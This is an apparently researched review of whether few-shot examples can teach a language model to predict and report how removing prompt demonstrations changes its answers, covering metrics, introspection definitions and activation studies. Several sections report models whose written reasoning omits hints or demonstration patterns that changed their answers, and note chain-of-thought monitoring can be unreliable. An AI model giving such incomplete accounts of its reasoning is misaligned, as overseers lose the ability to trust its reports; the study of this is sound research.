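# Can a few examples in the prompt teach a language model to report how prompt changes affect its answers?

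## What is being asked, and how a right answer is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, and these usually stay fixed afterward. Few-shot in-context learning is a way to get the model to do a task without changing its weights. The user writes a prompt containing a few solved examples of the task, called demonstrations, followed by an unsolved case for the model to complete. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations.

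Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave these terms their present meaning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, when they tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. In one of their illustrations, the zero-shot prompt only asks for the French translation of an English phrase, while the few-shot prompt first shows some English phrases with their French translations. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as the model could take in at once, and found that larger models often gained more from them.

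Why this works is less settled. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes demonstrations as supplying a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, and lists several rival theories of what the model computes when it picks up the pattern. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one it encountered in training. If demonstrations only identify a familiar task, a clear instruction could do the same, and deleting the demonstrations would often change nothing.

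Deleting the demonstrations from a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer. The question is whether the model can correctly predict, while the demonstrations are still in the prompt, what it would answer without them (a self-prediction), and whether adding a few correct self-reports to the prompt makes these predictions more accurate.

### Two uses of an example

In such an experiment, the model may have to report on the effect of the examples themselves. For instance, a prompt shows four labelled customer reviews and asks for the label of a fifth, and the user then asks, "If I took those four examples away, would your answer change?" *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses *x* for the whole input, *C* for the cue, which is the span of text suspected of affecting the answer, and *x*∖*C* for the input without the cue. The paper's own cues are suggested answers and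 framing instructions, but the notation fits a block of examples equally well.

Examples can also be used to teach the model to report. Before the user asks about the fifth review, the prompt shows several report examples, which are finished cases that each give a question about the model's own behaviour and the correct reply. This is still in-context learning, because the weights do not change, but the task is now self-report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examine experiments of this form, in which the correct replies are labels computed from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it produces internally between prompt and answer. Guo and colleagues change the weights instead, so their results bear on whether models can learn to self-report, and only indirectly on whether a few examples are enough.

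The two uses can interfere with each other. A report example about demonstrations has to contain or describe some demonstrations, so adding it to the prompt may change the answer that the question is about. The experimenter therefore has to measure the model's answers on prompts without any report examples.

No published experiment seems to have combined demonstrations as the cue, example reports to teach the model, and adequate controls. The closest studies mostly remove a planted hint or insert a misleading sentence.

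### Running both prompts

Anyone who can run a model can check its predictions about how a prompt edit will affect its answer, which is not true of most statements a model makes about itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, call the result of this check the behavioural ground truth. To check a yes-or-no prediction about whether the answer will change, they sample completions from the original and edited prompts and compare the most common answer from each. If the two differ, the edit has flipped the answer. One run of each prompt is often not enough, because models usually pick their words with some randomness and may give different answers to the same prompt.

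Suppose the fifth review reads "The battery died in a week, but the shop refunded me", and the instruction allows two labels, "negative" and "mixed". An experimenter runs the prompt with its four demonstrations 30 times and gets "negative" 22 times and "mixed" 8 times. She then deletes the demonstrations but keeps the instruction, and in another 30 runs gets "negative" 11 times and "mixed" 19 times. The most common answer has changed from "negative" to "mixed", so this is a flip, and the right reply to the user's question is yes. Keeping the instruction matters because it lists the permitted labels. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person can struggle to see what format a task requires without an example, and a flip would be of little interest if the model had merely stopped using those labels.

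The majority rule is crude because it depends only on which answer is most common, not on how large the change is. It would also have counted a flip if the counts had been 16 to 14 with the demonstrations and 14 to 16 without. That difference is only two runs in thirty, or about 7 percentage points, and its standard error is about 13 points. A drop from 30 "negative" answers to 16 is a large effect, but it would not count as a flip because "negative" is still the majority answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, also run each version of a prompt 30 times for their evaluation data, but they measure how much the rate of a given behaviour changes. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by 15 or less. Edits in between get neither label. In the invented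 case, "negative" falls by 37 points, so this rule would exclude it from the test.

Zeng and colleagues also use a graded measure, the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree when every run of the original prompt is paired with every run of the edited one. For the invented review, 506 of 900 pairs disagree, or 56%. Some disagreement would occur even without an edit, since two batches that both had the original counts of 22 and 8 would disagree in 39% of pairs.

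The ground truth also differs from model to model. In one of Zeng and colleagues' cases, the original prompt is an arithmetic problem about two people's weights, with the answer 623, and the edit inserts a false remark that one of them weighs a pound less. GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 3. All three predicted that their answer would stay the same, which was right only for Claude.

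Karvonen and colleagues concede that asking a model to predict the result of a prompt edit is not useful in itself, since one can easily make the edit and see the result. They defend the task as a proxy for questions of the same form whose answers can't be checked, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose an experimenter collects a hundred such questions and the answer flips in five of them. A model that always replies "no flip" scores 0.95 without any information about any particular case. Zeng and colleagues, who use this example, therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, a rule that sees only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour and gives the best constant reply. For yes-or-no questions with a share *p* of flips,

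dummy score *b* = the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*

skill score = *s* − *b*, where *s* is the share of self-predictions that match the ground truth.

The model that always outputs "no flip" has *s* = *b* = 0.95 and a skill of 0. If half the answers had flipped, its accuracy would have been 0.5 and its skill would still have been 0.

Zeng and colleagues give the range of the skill score as −1 to 1, which is correct for their tasks as a whole. On yes-or-no questions, however, the score cannot exceed 0.5, and when only 5% of cases are flips, a perfect predictor scores just 0.05. The score can also miss real predictive ability. Suppose five of 100 cases are flips, and a model predicts seven flips, three of them correctly. It has caught 60% of the flips and wrongly predicted a flip in about 4% of the other cases, which is far better than chance, yet its accuracy is 0.94 and its skill score is −0.01.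 A clearly positive skill score is therefore good evidence that the reports track individual cases, but a score near zero is only weak evidence that they don't when one answer is much more common than the other.

The remedy is to balance the questions or to use a measure that the imbalance does not distort. Karvonen and colleagues take up to two true and up to two false claims from each behaviour they investigate. Besides accuracy, they report the AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor scores a true claim higher than a false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

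When all the demonstrations are deleted from a prompt, always guessing "no flip" may often be right, and more often for large models than for small ones. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) used an automatic procedure to cut parts of few-shot prompts for as long as the content of the output survived. On average it removed 65.3% of the characters, with 85.8% removed for Llama-3.3-70B and only 51.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. This evidence is only suggestive, because the procedure searched for text that could be removed, including the wording around the examples, and did not delete all the demonstrations at once.

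The wording of the question can also bias the replies. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests an edit that restores a missing input. A model names a film's genres from text alone, then predicts which genres it would name if it also saw the poster. The standard question told the model to repeat its genres if the poster would not change them, and called this the expected answer in that case. A low rate of predicted change could therefore reflect either the model's estimate or compliance with the hint, so the study reran the test with other wordings. Such a hint would be a more serious problem with demonstrations, because where flips are rare it steers the model towards the dummy predictor's reply and therefore towards high accuracy.

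### Four routes to a correct prediction

Even a high skill score leaves open how the model arrived at its replies. There are at least four ways.

Demonstrations influence the answer through the model's hidden states. Those states might also carry information about how strong the influence was, which later computation might turn into a report. That information would not be quite enough to tell whether the demonstrations changed the answer, though, because they can strongly favor an answer the model would have given anyway.

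The model might simulate the other run by working out, in written reasoning or hidden computation, how it would answer the bare question, and comparing that with the answer it gave. This requires no record of what influenced the original answer, but the model must ignore the demonstrations during the simulation.

The model might infer the reply from the text and from general knowledge of language models. For example, it could guess that demonstrations with an unusual labelling scheme will very likely change the answer, and that demonstrations placed before "What is 2 + 2?" will not. Training data contain plenty of writing about how language models behave, so another model could make the same guess from the same text.

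Finally, the model might copy a pattern in the report examples. If four of the five examples end in "no", or if the "yes" examples all happen to have long questions, continuing that pattern gives correct replies wherever the new questions follow it too.

Zeng and colleagues say that their scores do not separate internal access from cues in the prompt or general knowledge, and they use the term "self-modeling" to avoid claiming that a good score shows introspection. Guo and colleagues do use the word "introspection", but behaviourally, for explanations that match the model's own outputs. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a stricter definition that requires an accurate description of an internal state and a causal process that links the state to the report. They call this definition lightweight. A model meets it if it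 writes a sentence, looks at how wild the sentence is, and correctly infers whether its temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks words) was high or low.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too generous. In their analogy, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person then wakes, reads the thermometer and announces a fever. The announcement is correct and was caused by the person's body, but anyone could have read the thermometer. They reserve the word "introspection" for a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is one form of the requirement for privileged access, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of tests for such access as mixed so far.

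Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation *about* the model's first-order, task-related states. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be reliable and causally connected to what it reports without representing anything about itself.

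None of these authors framed a definition with the removal of demonstrations in mind. Applied to it, the definitions come out roughly as follows.

| Route | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an internal trace | Yes | Yes, if no equally cheap outside method does as well | Only if the report comes from a second-order representation |
| Simulating the other run | Yes | On the same condition, which is hard to meet here | No, though it can show privileged access |
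| Inferring from the text | Only where the text itself carries the effect of an internal state | No | No |
| Copying the report examples | No | No | No |

Simulation doesn't easily meet Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider who can query the model can run the zero-shot prompt once, using about as much compute as asking for a report. Taken literally, the definition might rule out nearly every self-report about demonstrations. It is more useful when the outsider cannot query the model, or when the question is about an internal state rather than an output.

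Lindsey's criteria, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), are closer to Singh and colleagues' position. A report can be accurate but ungrounded, as when a model calls itself a transformer (the usual design of such models) because it learned the phrase in training. To be grounded, a report must causally depend on the state it describes, and it must be more than a direct translation of that state into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) shows what it takes to test this. The experimenters alter hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, so the model cannot infer the change from the text. Deleting demonstrations changes the text itself, so a demonstration experiment cannot use that safeguard.

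### Where to put the question

The experimenter can ask the model in the same conversation, straight after its answer, or in a fresh one. Karvonen and colleagues ask in a follow-up turn of the same conversation: "If the hint were removed from the prompt, would your answer change?" The model can then still access any trace that the original run left in its hidden states, but the cue is also still in its context. If the cue is a set of demonstrations, they continue to influence the model and may pull its imagined zero-shot answer towards the few-shot one. In the invented case, a model still influenced by four labelled reviews might predict that it would say "negative" without them too, and wrongly reply that nothing would change. That error would come from the demonstrations' effect on the model's simulation, and would not prove that the model has no usable information about itself.

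Asking in a fresh conversation does not necessarily solve this problem. Zeng and colleagues ask their question in a separate query, but that query reproduces both versions of the prompt, with the changes marked. Guo and colleagues' question begins with the full original input, including the cue. These models process text from left to right, so an identical opening produces identical hidden states up to the point where the question starts, and both the cue's influence and any trace of it return. The influence disappears only if the fresh conversation omits the demonstrations or merely describes them, but then the model has no trace to read. Half of the task also becomes trivial, because a model that sees only the bare question can find its zero-shot answer by answering it. It still has to predict the answer it would give with demonstrations it cannot see.

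It also matters whether the model can see its earlier answer, as it always can in the same conversation. Zeng and colleagues used separate queries, and their flip question showed the earlier answer in only some cases. When they showed it every time, the average accuracy of six models rose only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.764. Their prompt edits changed instructions and remarks, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison with demonstrations.

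## How examples in a prompt change an answer, and what models say about it

A model can correctly predict that its answer would change without the demonstrations but leave out how they changed it, which a full report would have to include. Suppose the four labelled reviews moved the answer on the fifth from "mixed" to "negative". They show a format, in which one word follows each review. They also show which labels are in use, and if none of the four is labelled "mixed", the model may have stopped using that label. The way reviews are paired with labels may suggest a rule, for instance that a refund doesn't make up for a broken product. Finally, the order of the reviews may matter. If the last two labels are both "negative", the model may just have continued the run.

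These explanations lead to different predictions. If the run of labels was responsible, reordering the four reviews could change the answer back to "mixed", but if the model was following a rule, the answer should stay the same. "I followed the examples" is consistent with all of these explanations, so it explains very little.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried to separate these influences by corrupting one property of the demonstrations at a time. They tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the permitted set lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three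 of the four set-ups they compared. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model scored each label given the input, but hardly at all when the model scored the input given each label.

The models seemed to pick up the set of labels and the kind of text from the demonstrations, but not which label went with which text. Even when every label in the demonstrations was wrong, the models kept at least 92% of the gain over a zero-shot prompt in three of four set-ups.

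These are averages, but a self-prediction is about one answer. If random labels turn ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. Min and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean a model can safely report that the labels made no difference.

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels instead of randomising them, so that every "positive" example was labelled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually followed the swapped labels. None of the GPT-3 models, including the largest, did worse than guessing. Much of the apparent conflict with Min and colleagues disappears because they tested nothing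 larger than GPT-3 and used random labels, which give a model no consistent rule to follow.

Training matters as well as size. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. The tuned versions were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following swapped ones. When all the labels in the examples were swapped, accuracy measured against the correct labels fell as low as 31% for the original models but never fell below chance for the tuned ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reported that training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow swapped labels.

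More recent work on small models agrees with the older results on swapping. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the swapped label on 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, about what chance would produce. But labels can still affect small models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight demonstrations that all had the same label. When the task was to decide whether a description fits a dog or a cat, eight "cat" demonstrations reduced accuracy on dog descriptions to 12% or less. Three of the models had scored 90 to 100% zero-shot, so deleting the demonstrations would have changed most of their answers on dog descriptions.

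Liu also used nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", in varying combinations. Four base models, which had not gone through instruction tuning, then put 42 to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words they had seen and less than 0.2% on "dog". The set of labels mostly determined these answers, so a truthful report would have to mention it. Instruction-tuned models also showed the effect when given the bare prompt, but the usual chat format reduced it considerably in one of them.

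It is harder to say how often deleting demonstrations flips an answer in today's larger models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that proprietary models gained less from demonstrations than open ones, and attributes this to their stronger prior knowledge. Small gains would suggest few flips if demonstrations only helped, but they can also lower accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave demonstrations with fully worked solutions to five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. On one set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by roughly 6 to 16% with one demonstration and by up to 35% with three. Even a single labelled demonstration can shift answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, the proportions of two models' answers were closer to the true proportions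 with no demonstration than with one, whatever its label.

### How a model copies from examples or infers the task

Researchers have identified some of the internal mechanisms involved. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When the current word has occurred before, a type of attention head called an induction head finds what came after it last time and makes that continuation more likely. Suppose each review in a prompt is followed by "Label:" and a verdict, except the last, which has only "Label:". The head matches the final "Label:" to the earlier ones and raises the probability of the verdicts that came after them. This could extend a run of "negative" without using the content of the last review.

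Other heads extract the task from the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the heads with the largest causal effect on few-shot answers, in tasks such as naming a country's capital or turning singular nouns into plurals. These heads attended most strongly to the output of each demonstration. Together they produce a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. Only some of them also acted as induction heads on random repeated text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise concludes that function-vector heads and induction heads are distinct but correlated. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue abstract patterns instead of literal words, and their output resembles a function vector.

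This affects what a model could report even if it had good access to its own hidden states. A function vector may encode the task without encoding what each demonstration contributed or what the model would have answered with a different prompt.

Something close to the zero-shot answer does seem to be present, at least briefly, inside a model that outputs the opposite. Liu decoded the hidden states of a small Llama model layer by layer while it answered after eight "cat" demonstrations. The middle layers favoured the correct "dog" almost every time, but later layers overrode it. In another small model, Liu copied the attention outputs of three layers from a run with correctly labelled demonstrations into a run with the all-"cat" ones. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the correctly labelled run. Decoding this information doesn't show that the model can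 use it in a report, and none of these experiments asked the model about itself.

### Explanations that leave out the pattern

Turpin and colleagues (2023) compared how the examples in a prompt influenced models' answers with how the models explained those answers. In one test, they reordered the answer options in the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The model then wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a new question. The position of the right answer in other questions is no reason to choose "(A)" in this one, so if the pattern led the model to choose "(A)", an explanation that left this out would be incomplete.

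The models included GPT-3.5, and the questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that biasing features of this kind systematically influenced the answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. The options within the demonstrations were reordered, while the demonstrations themselves stayed in the prompt. The result therefore shows that an influence from demonstrations can go unmentioned, but not how the models would have answered if asked about deleting the demonstrations.

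In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 100 medical exam questions, each after three demonstrations whose correct answer was always "B". When the correct answer to the exam question was another letter, the models chose B only 1 to 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position, but this was mostly accurate because the pattern had hardly any effect. Three answers in a row is also a fairly weak pattern. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) used much harder questions in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, and found that models influenced by positional patterns in demonstrations rarely mentioned them in their written reasoning.

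Afolabi and colleagues got a very different result when they gave the models no demonstrations, only a blunt hint such as "The correct answer is option B". The models followed wrong hints 74 to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did.

### How often reasoning models mention a hint

Chua and Evans (2025) made the comparison with several kinds of cue in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. They ran each multiple-choice question with and without the cue, and kept the cases where adding it switched the answer to the option the cue pointed to. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning explicitly described the cue's influence, and merely repeating the cue did not count. The table gives the share of switched answers whose reasoning met this standard.

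| Added cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the right answer in each demonstration, and beside one option in the question | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An inserted answer that the model would not normally give | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

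The three reasoning models did better than the others on most cues, but they all described the pattern in the demonstrations much less often than the professor's opinion. In the test closest to removing a demonstration, Chua and Evans added one that contained the test question itself with a wrong label, and warned in the prompt that some labels might be wrong. When this switched the answer, the Gemini reasoning model described the influence 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best non-reasoning model. Removing that demonstration would restore the original prompt, so a model that described its influence had reported, without being asked, roughly how removing it would change the answer.

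How often models acknowledge the hints that changed their answers varies widely between studies. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose figures Young repeats, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on the same six categories of hint, worded more explicitly, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Models acknowledged hints least often, 35.5% of the time, when the hint said the model had chosen an answer earlier. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. None of the hints Young scored for acknowledgement was a set of demonstrations.

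Part of the variation comes from the judge. Young scored the same 10,276 changed answers in two ways. The overall rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and 82.6% with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%, so a single percentage from such a study is hard to interpret without its scoring rule. The rate also depends on which text is scored. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time.

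Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated Chen and colleagues' test on 30 models in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*. One of their hints put a black square beside the hinted option across ten demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it on 24% of the questions where it pointed to a wrong answer, so patterns in demonstrations still affect some recent models' answers. Over all six hints, all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Some of that gap may come from models that would have found the right answer on a second attempt anyway. When the researchers dropped questions that a model ever got right without the hint, the median gap fell to 19 points but remained in all 30 models.

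People usually add demonstrations because they help. If the same tendency holds for demonstrations, a model would be least likely to acknowledge them when they worked as the user wanted. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

Acknowledgement rates, however, measure whether a model mentions a cue in its reasoning, not how well it predicts the cue's effect. Nobody asked the models in these tests whether the cue mattered, and a model that omits a cue from its reasoning might still answer that question correctly. The rates also cover only answers that changed, so a model that acknowledged the cue's influence every time, even where it had none, would score 100%.

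### Removing one demonstration at a time

To find out which demonstration mattered, an experimenter can delete each in turn and put it back. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define a leave-one-out score for any piece of a prompt. Applied to demonstrations, with *R* for the model's original response, *Q* for the question and *D* for the full set of demonstrations, it is

score of demonstration *i* = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *D*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *D* without *i*).

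A positive score means the original response becomes less likely without that demonstration. Scoring four demonstrations takes five calculations, one with the full prompt and one with each demonstration deleted. The score measures support for the original response, but it doesn't show whether another answer would become more likely than the original, so it can't replace the behavioural ground truth.

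The four scores may not add up to the effect of deleting all four demonstrations. The table uses two invented prompts, each with four labelled reviews as demonstrations. It gives the probability that the model labels the fifth review "negative" when the only alternative is "mixed".

| Deleted | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Only review 1 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Only review 2 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
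| Only review 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Only review 4 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the first prompt the reviews are redundant, because any three of them have almost the same effect as all four. Each has a score of about 0.04 (using natural logarithms), and the scores sum to 0.17. Deleting all four reviews lowers the log probability by 0.68, four times that sum, and flips the answer, although no single deletion does. In the second prompt, reviews 1 and 2 affect the answer only when both are present. Each has a score of 0.68, so the sum is 1.36, twice the effect of deleting all the reviews.

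Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that sums can work well for paragraphs that a model reads to answer factual questions. They scored each sentence, and the sum of a paragraph's scores correlated at 0.97 with the effect of deleting the whole paragraph. But a few sentences in such a paragraph usually hold the needed fact, and the rest contribute little. Demonstrations are more likely to be redundant because they all illustrate the same task. Min and colleagues found that performance rose little beyond eight demonstrations, while even four were clearly better than none. Going from sixteen to eight would therefore lower performance only slightly on average, and deleting the remaining eight would lower it much more.

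Interactions in the other direction also seem possible. The largest model in *In-Context Fixation* got 42% of the dog descriptions right when seven demonstrations were labelled "cat" and one "dog", but none right when all eight were labelled "cat". That experiment relabelled a demonstration instead of deleting one, but it shows how much the effect of one example can depend on the others. Nobody seems to have directly compared deleting single demonstrations with deleting all of them.

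Deleting one demonstration also changes the label balance or order of those that remain. If two of the four reviews are "negative" and two "mixed", deleting one leaves a majority for one label, and deleting the last one puts a different review next to the question. Such side effects can be large. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering demonstrations moved accuracy by about 15% in either direction. Deleting all four leaves no majority or order to affect the answer, so a model could be right about every single deletion and still be wrong about deleting the whole set.

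## The case that a few examples let a model report on itself

When four labelled reviews change a model's answer from "mixed" to "negative", they do so through the model's hidden states, or activations, which the model can still use when the user asks whether the answer would change without the reviews. The model therefore already has at least some information about what drove its answer. On this view, models often leave an influence out of their explanations because nothing in the prompt indicates which of their many internal quantities to describe.

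*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two findings from earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.64 and rounded down, it correctly reported its steps. When it added 36 and 59, one of its mechanisms responded to sums near 92, but its explanation left this out and gave steps it had not used.

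A few example reports might correct that kind of failure without any training. Few-shot prompts are good at showing a model which of several possible tasks the user wants, and reporting an internal quantity could be one of those tasks. For this to work, the activations must carry the information in a form the model can use, and a few examples must be enough to make the model base its report on that information.

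### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An and colleagues tested this with neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience. A person watches a score computed from their own brain activity, such as a measure of fear while they look at pictures of spiders, and learns to change it. The version for language models uses short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

1. Choose a direction in activation space. A direction is a list of weights *w*, one for each number in a hidden state. Some directions came from logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Others came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, whatever those directions mean.
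2. Score each sentence. Average the hidden states at one layer over the whole sentence to get *h*, and compute *a* = *w* · *h*.
3. Turn the score into a label, which is 1 if *a* is at least the median score and 0 if it is lower.
4. Put a series of sentences in the prompt, each followed by its label. The instructions describe the label as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence", but don't mention the direction or the layer.
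5. Add a new sentence and check whether the model gives a higher probability to "1" or to "0" as its label.

If a hidden state had only three numbers, an average state of (2, −1, 0.5) and weights of (0.6, 0.8, 0) would give a score of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the median score were 0.1, the label would be 1 because 0.4 is above it. The median splits the labels evenly, so a dummy predictor is right about half the time.

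The study used 1,200 sentences, half to find the directions and half for the experiments, and seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 70 billion weights. The main result on reporting is for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy Ji-An and colleagues plot against the number of examples. Accuracy rose with more examples, fastest for the direction that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and then levelled off. It was lower for the principal components, and lowest for those that account for little of the variation in the activations. "A few examples" may understate the number used, since the prompts held up to 256 in a companion task where the model had to shift its activations towards a given label.

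A logistic regression with full access to the model's activations also predicted the labels much more accurately than the model did. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that a model can report only a small part of what its activations encode. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own written reasoning, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026). The optimistic view is therefore most plausible for some internal quantities, and whether these include the influence of demonstrations is an open question.

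It is also uncertain whether the model was reading its activations. It reported best on the direction that matches an ordinary moral judgement, which it could make from the sentence alone. Singh and colleagues later found that classifiers given only the input did about as well on the principal-component labels. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond those already seen in ordinary in-context learning.

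Even if the model did read its activations, the rising curve may not appear for questions about prompt changes. In this experiment, the model can learn which score the experimenter means only from the examples. Without them it has to guess, so anything it learns from them will raise its accuracy. The question "Would your answer change if I removed the four reviews?" is clear without examples, so report examples have less to add. They could still help by showing how often the answer flips and in what kinds of case, or by leading the model to base its reply on an internal signal instead of a standard explanation.

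### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

The next study is closer to demonstrations because it concerns the strength of competing answers. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B factual questions preceded by a false claim. One prompt cited the BBC as saying that New York is the capital of France, then asked what the capital of France is. The prompt's answer, "New York", competed with "Paris", the answer favoured by the model's stored knowledge. The models wrote out some reasoning before giving a final answer.

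To measure how strongly each answer was present inside the model, the researchers took hidden states from the reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted that hidden state as encoding Paris. The *belief dominance* of an answer *b* is the share of hidden states that encode it:

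BD(*b*) = (number of hidden states that encode *b*) / (number of positions × number of layers)

Suppose the reasoning has 40 positions and the researchers examine 10 layers, which makes 400 hidden states. If 120 encode Paris and 200 encode New York, the two scores are 0.30 and 0.50.

These scores seem to measure something that affects the answer. When the researchers added to the model's computation a hidden state that encoded the losing answer, the balance between the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 67 to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those cases include shifts of any size, so the final answer may often have stayed the same.

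For the reporting test, the researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high groups and put 30 questions with their group labels in the prompt, ten from each group. The model then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 48% of the time about the stored answer and 42% about the answer in the prompt, while Llama was right 46% and 54% of the time. The researchers also used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", where the two candidate answers are the things "it" could refer to. Gemma was right 39% and 43% of the time on these, but Llama only 34% and 35%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

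Random guessing is easy to beat here, because the three groups were not of equal size. For the factual questions, Singh and colleagues counted 42% of cases in the largest group for the stored answer and 57% for the answer in the prompt. Measured against always guessing the largest group, the skill scores for the stored answer and the answer in the prompt are 0.06 and −0.15 for Gemma, and 0.04 and −0.03 for Llama. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the prompt showed equal numbers of each label, so the model couldn't tell which was most common. Still, the reports were right only about half the time at best.

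A model could also predict part of the score from the source named in the text, without reading its own activations. In Gemma, the median difference between the two dominance scores (stored answer minus prompt answer) was −0.22 when the false claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it came from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

A test that left the text unchanged provides better evidence. While the model processed the question, the researchers inserted a hidden state that encoded the prompt's answer. On factual questions, Gemma then labelled the dominance of that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and "low" in 20%, down from 54%. Its labels for the stored answer moved the other way, though less. Llama's labels also shifted clearly on factual questions, but not on the pronoun sentences. Since the visible text was the same in both conditions, the labels must have depended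 on the activations. The optimistic view requires this dependence, but a report can depend on an internal state without being *about* that state, and Singh and colleagues dispute that these labels were about the model's internal state.

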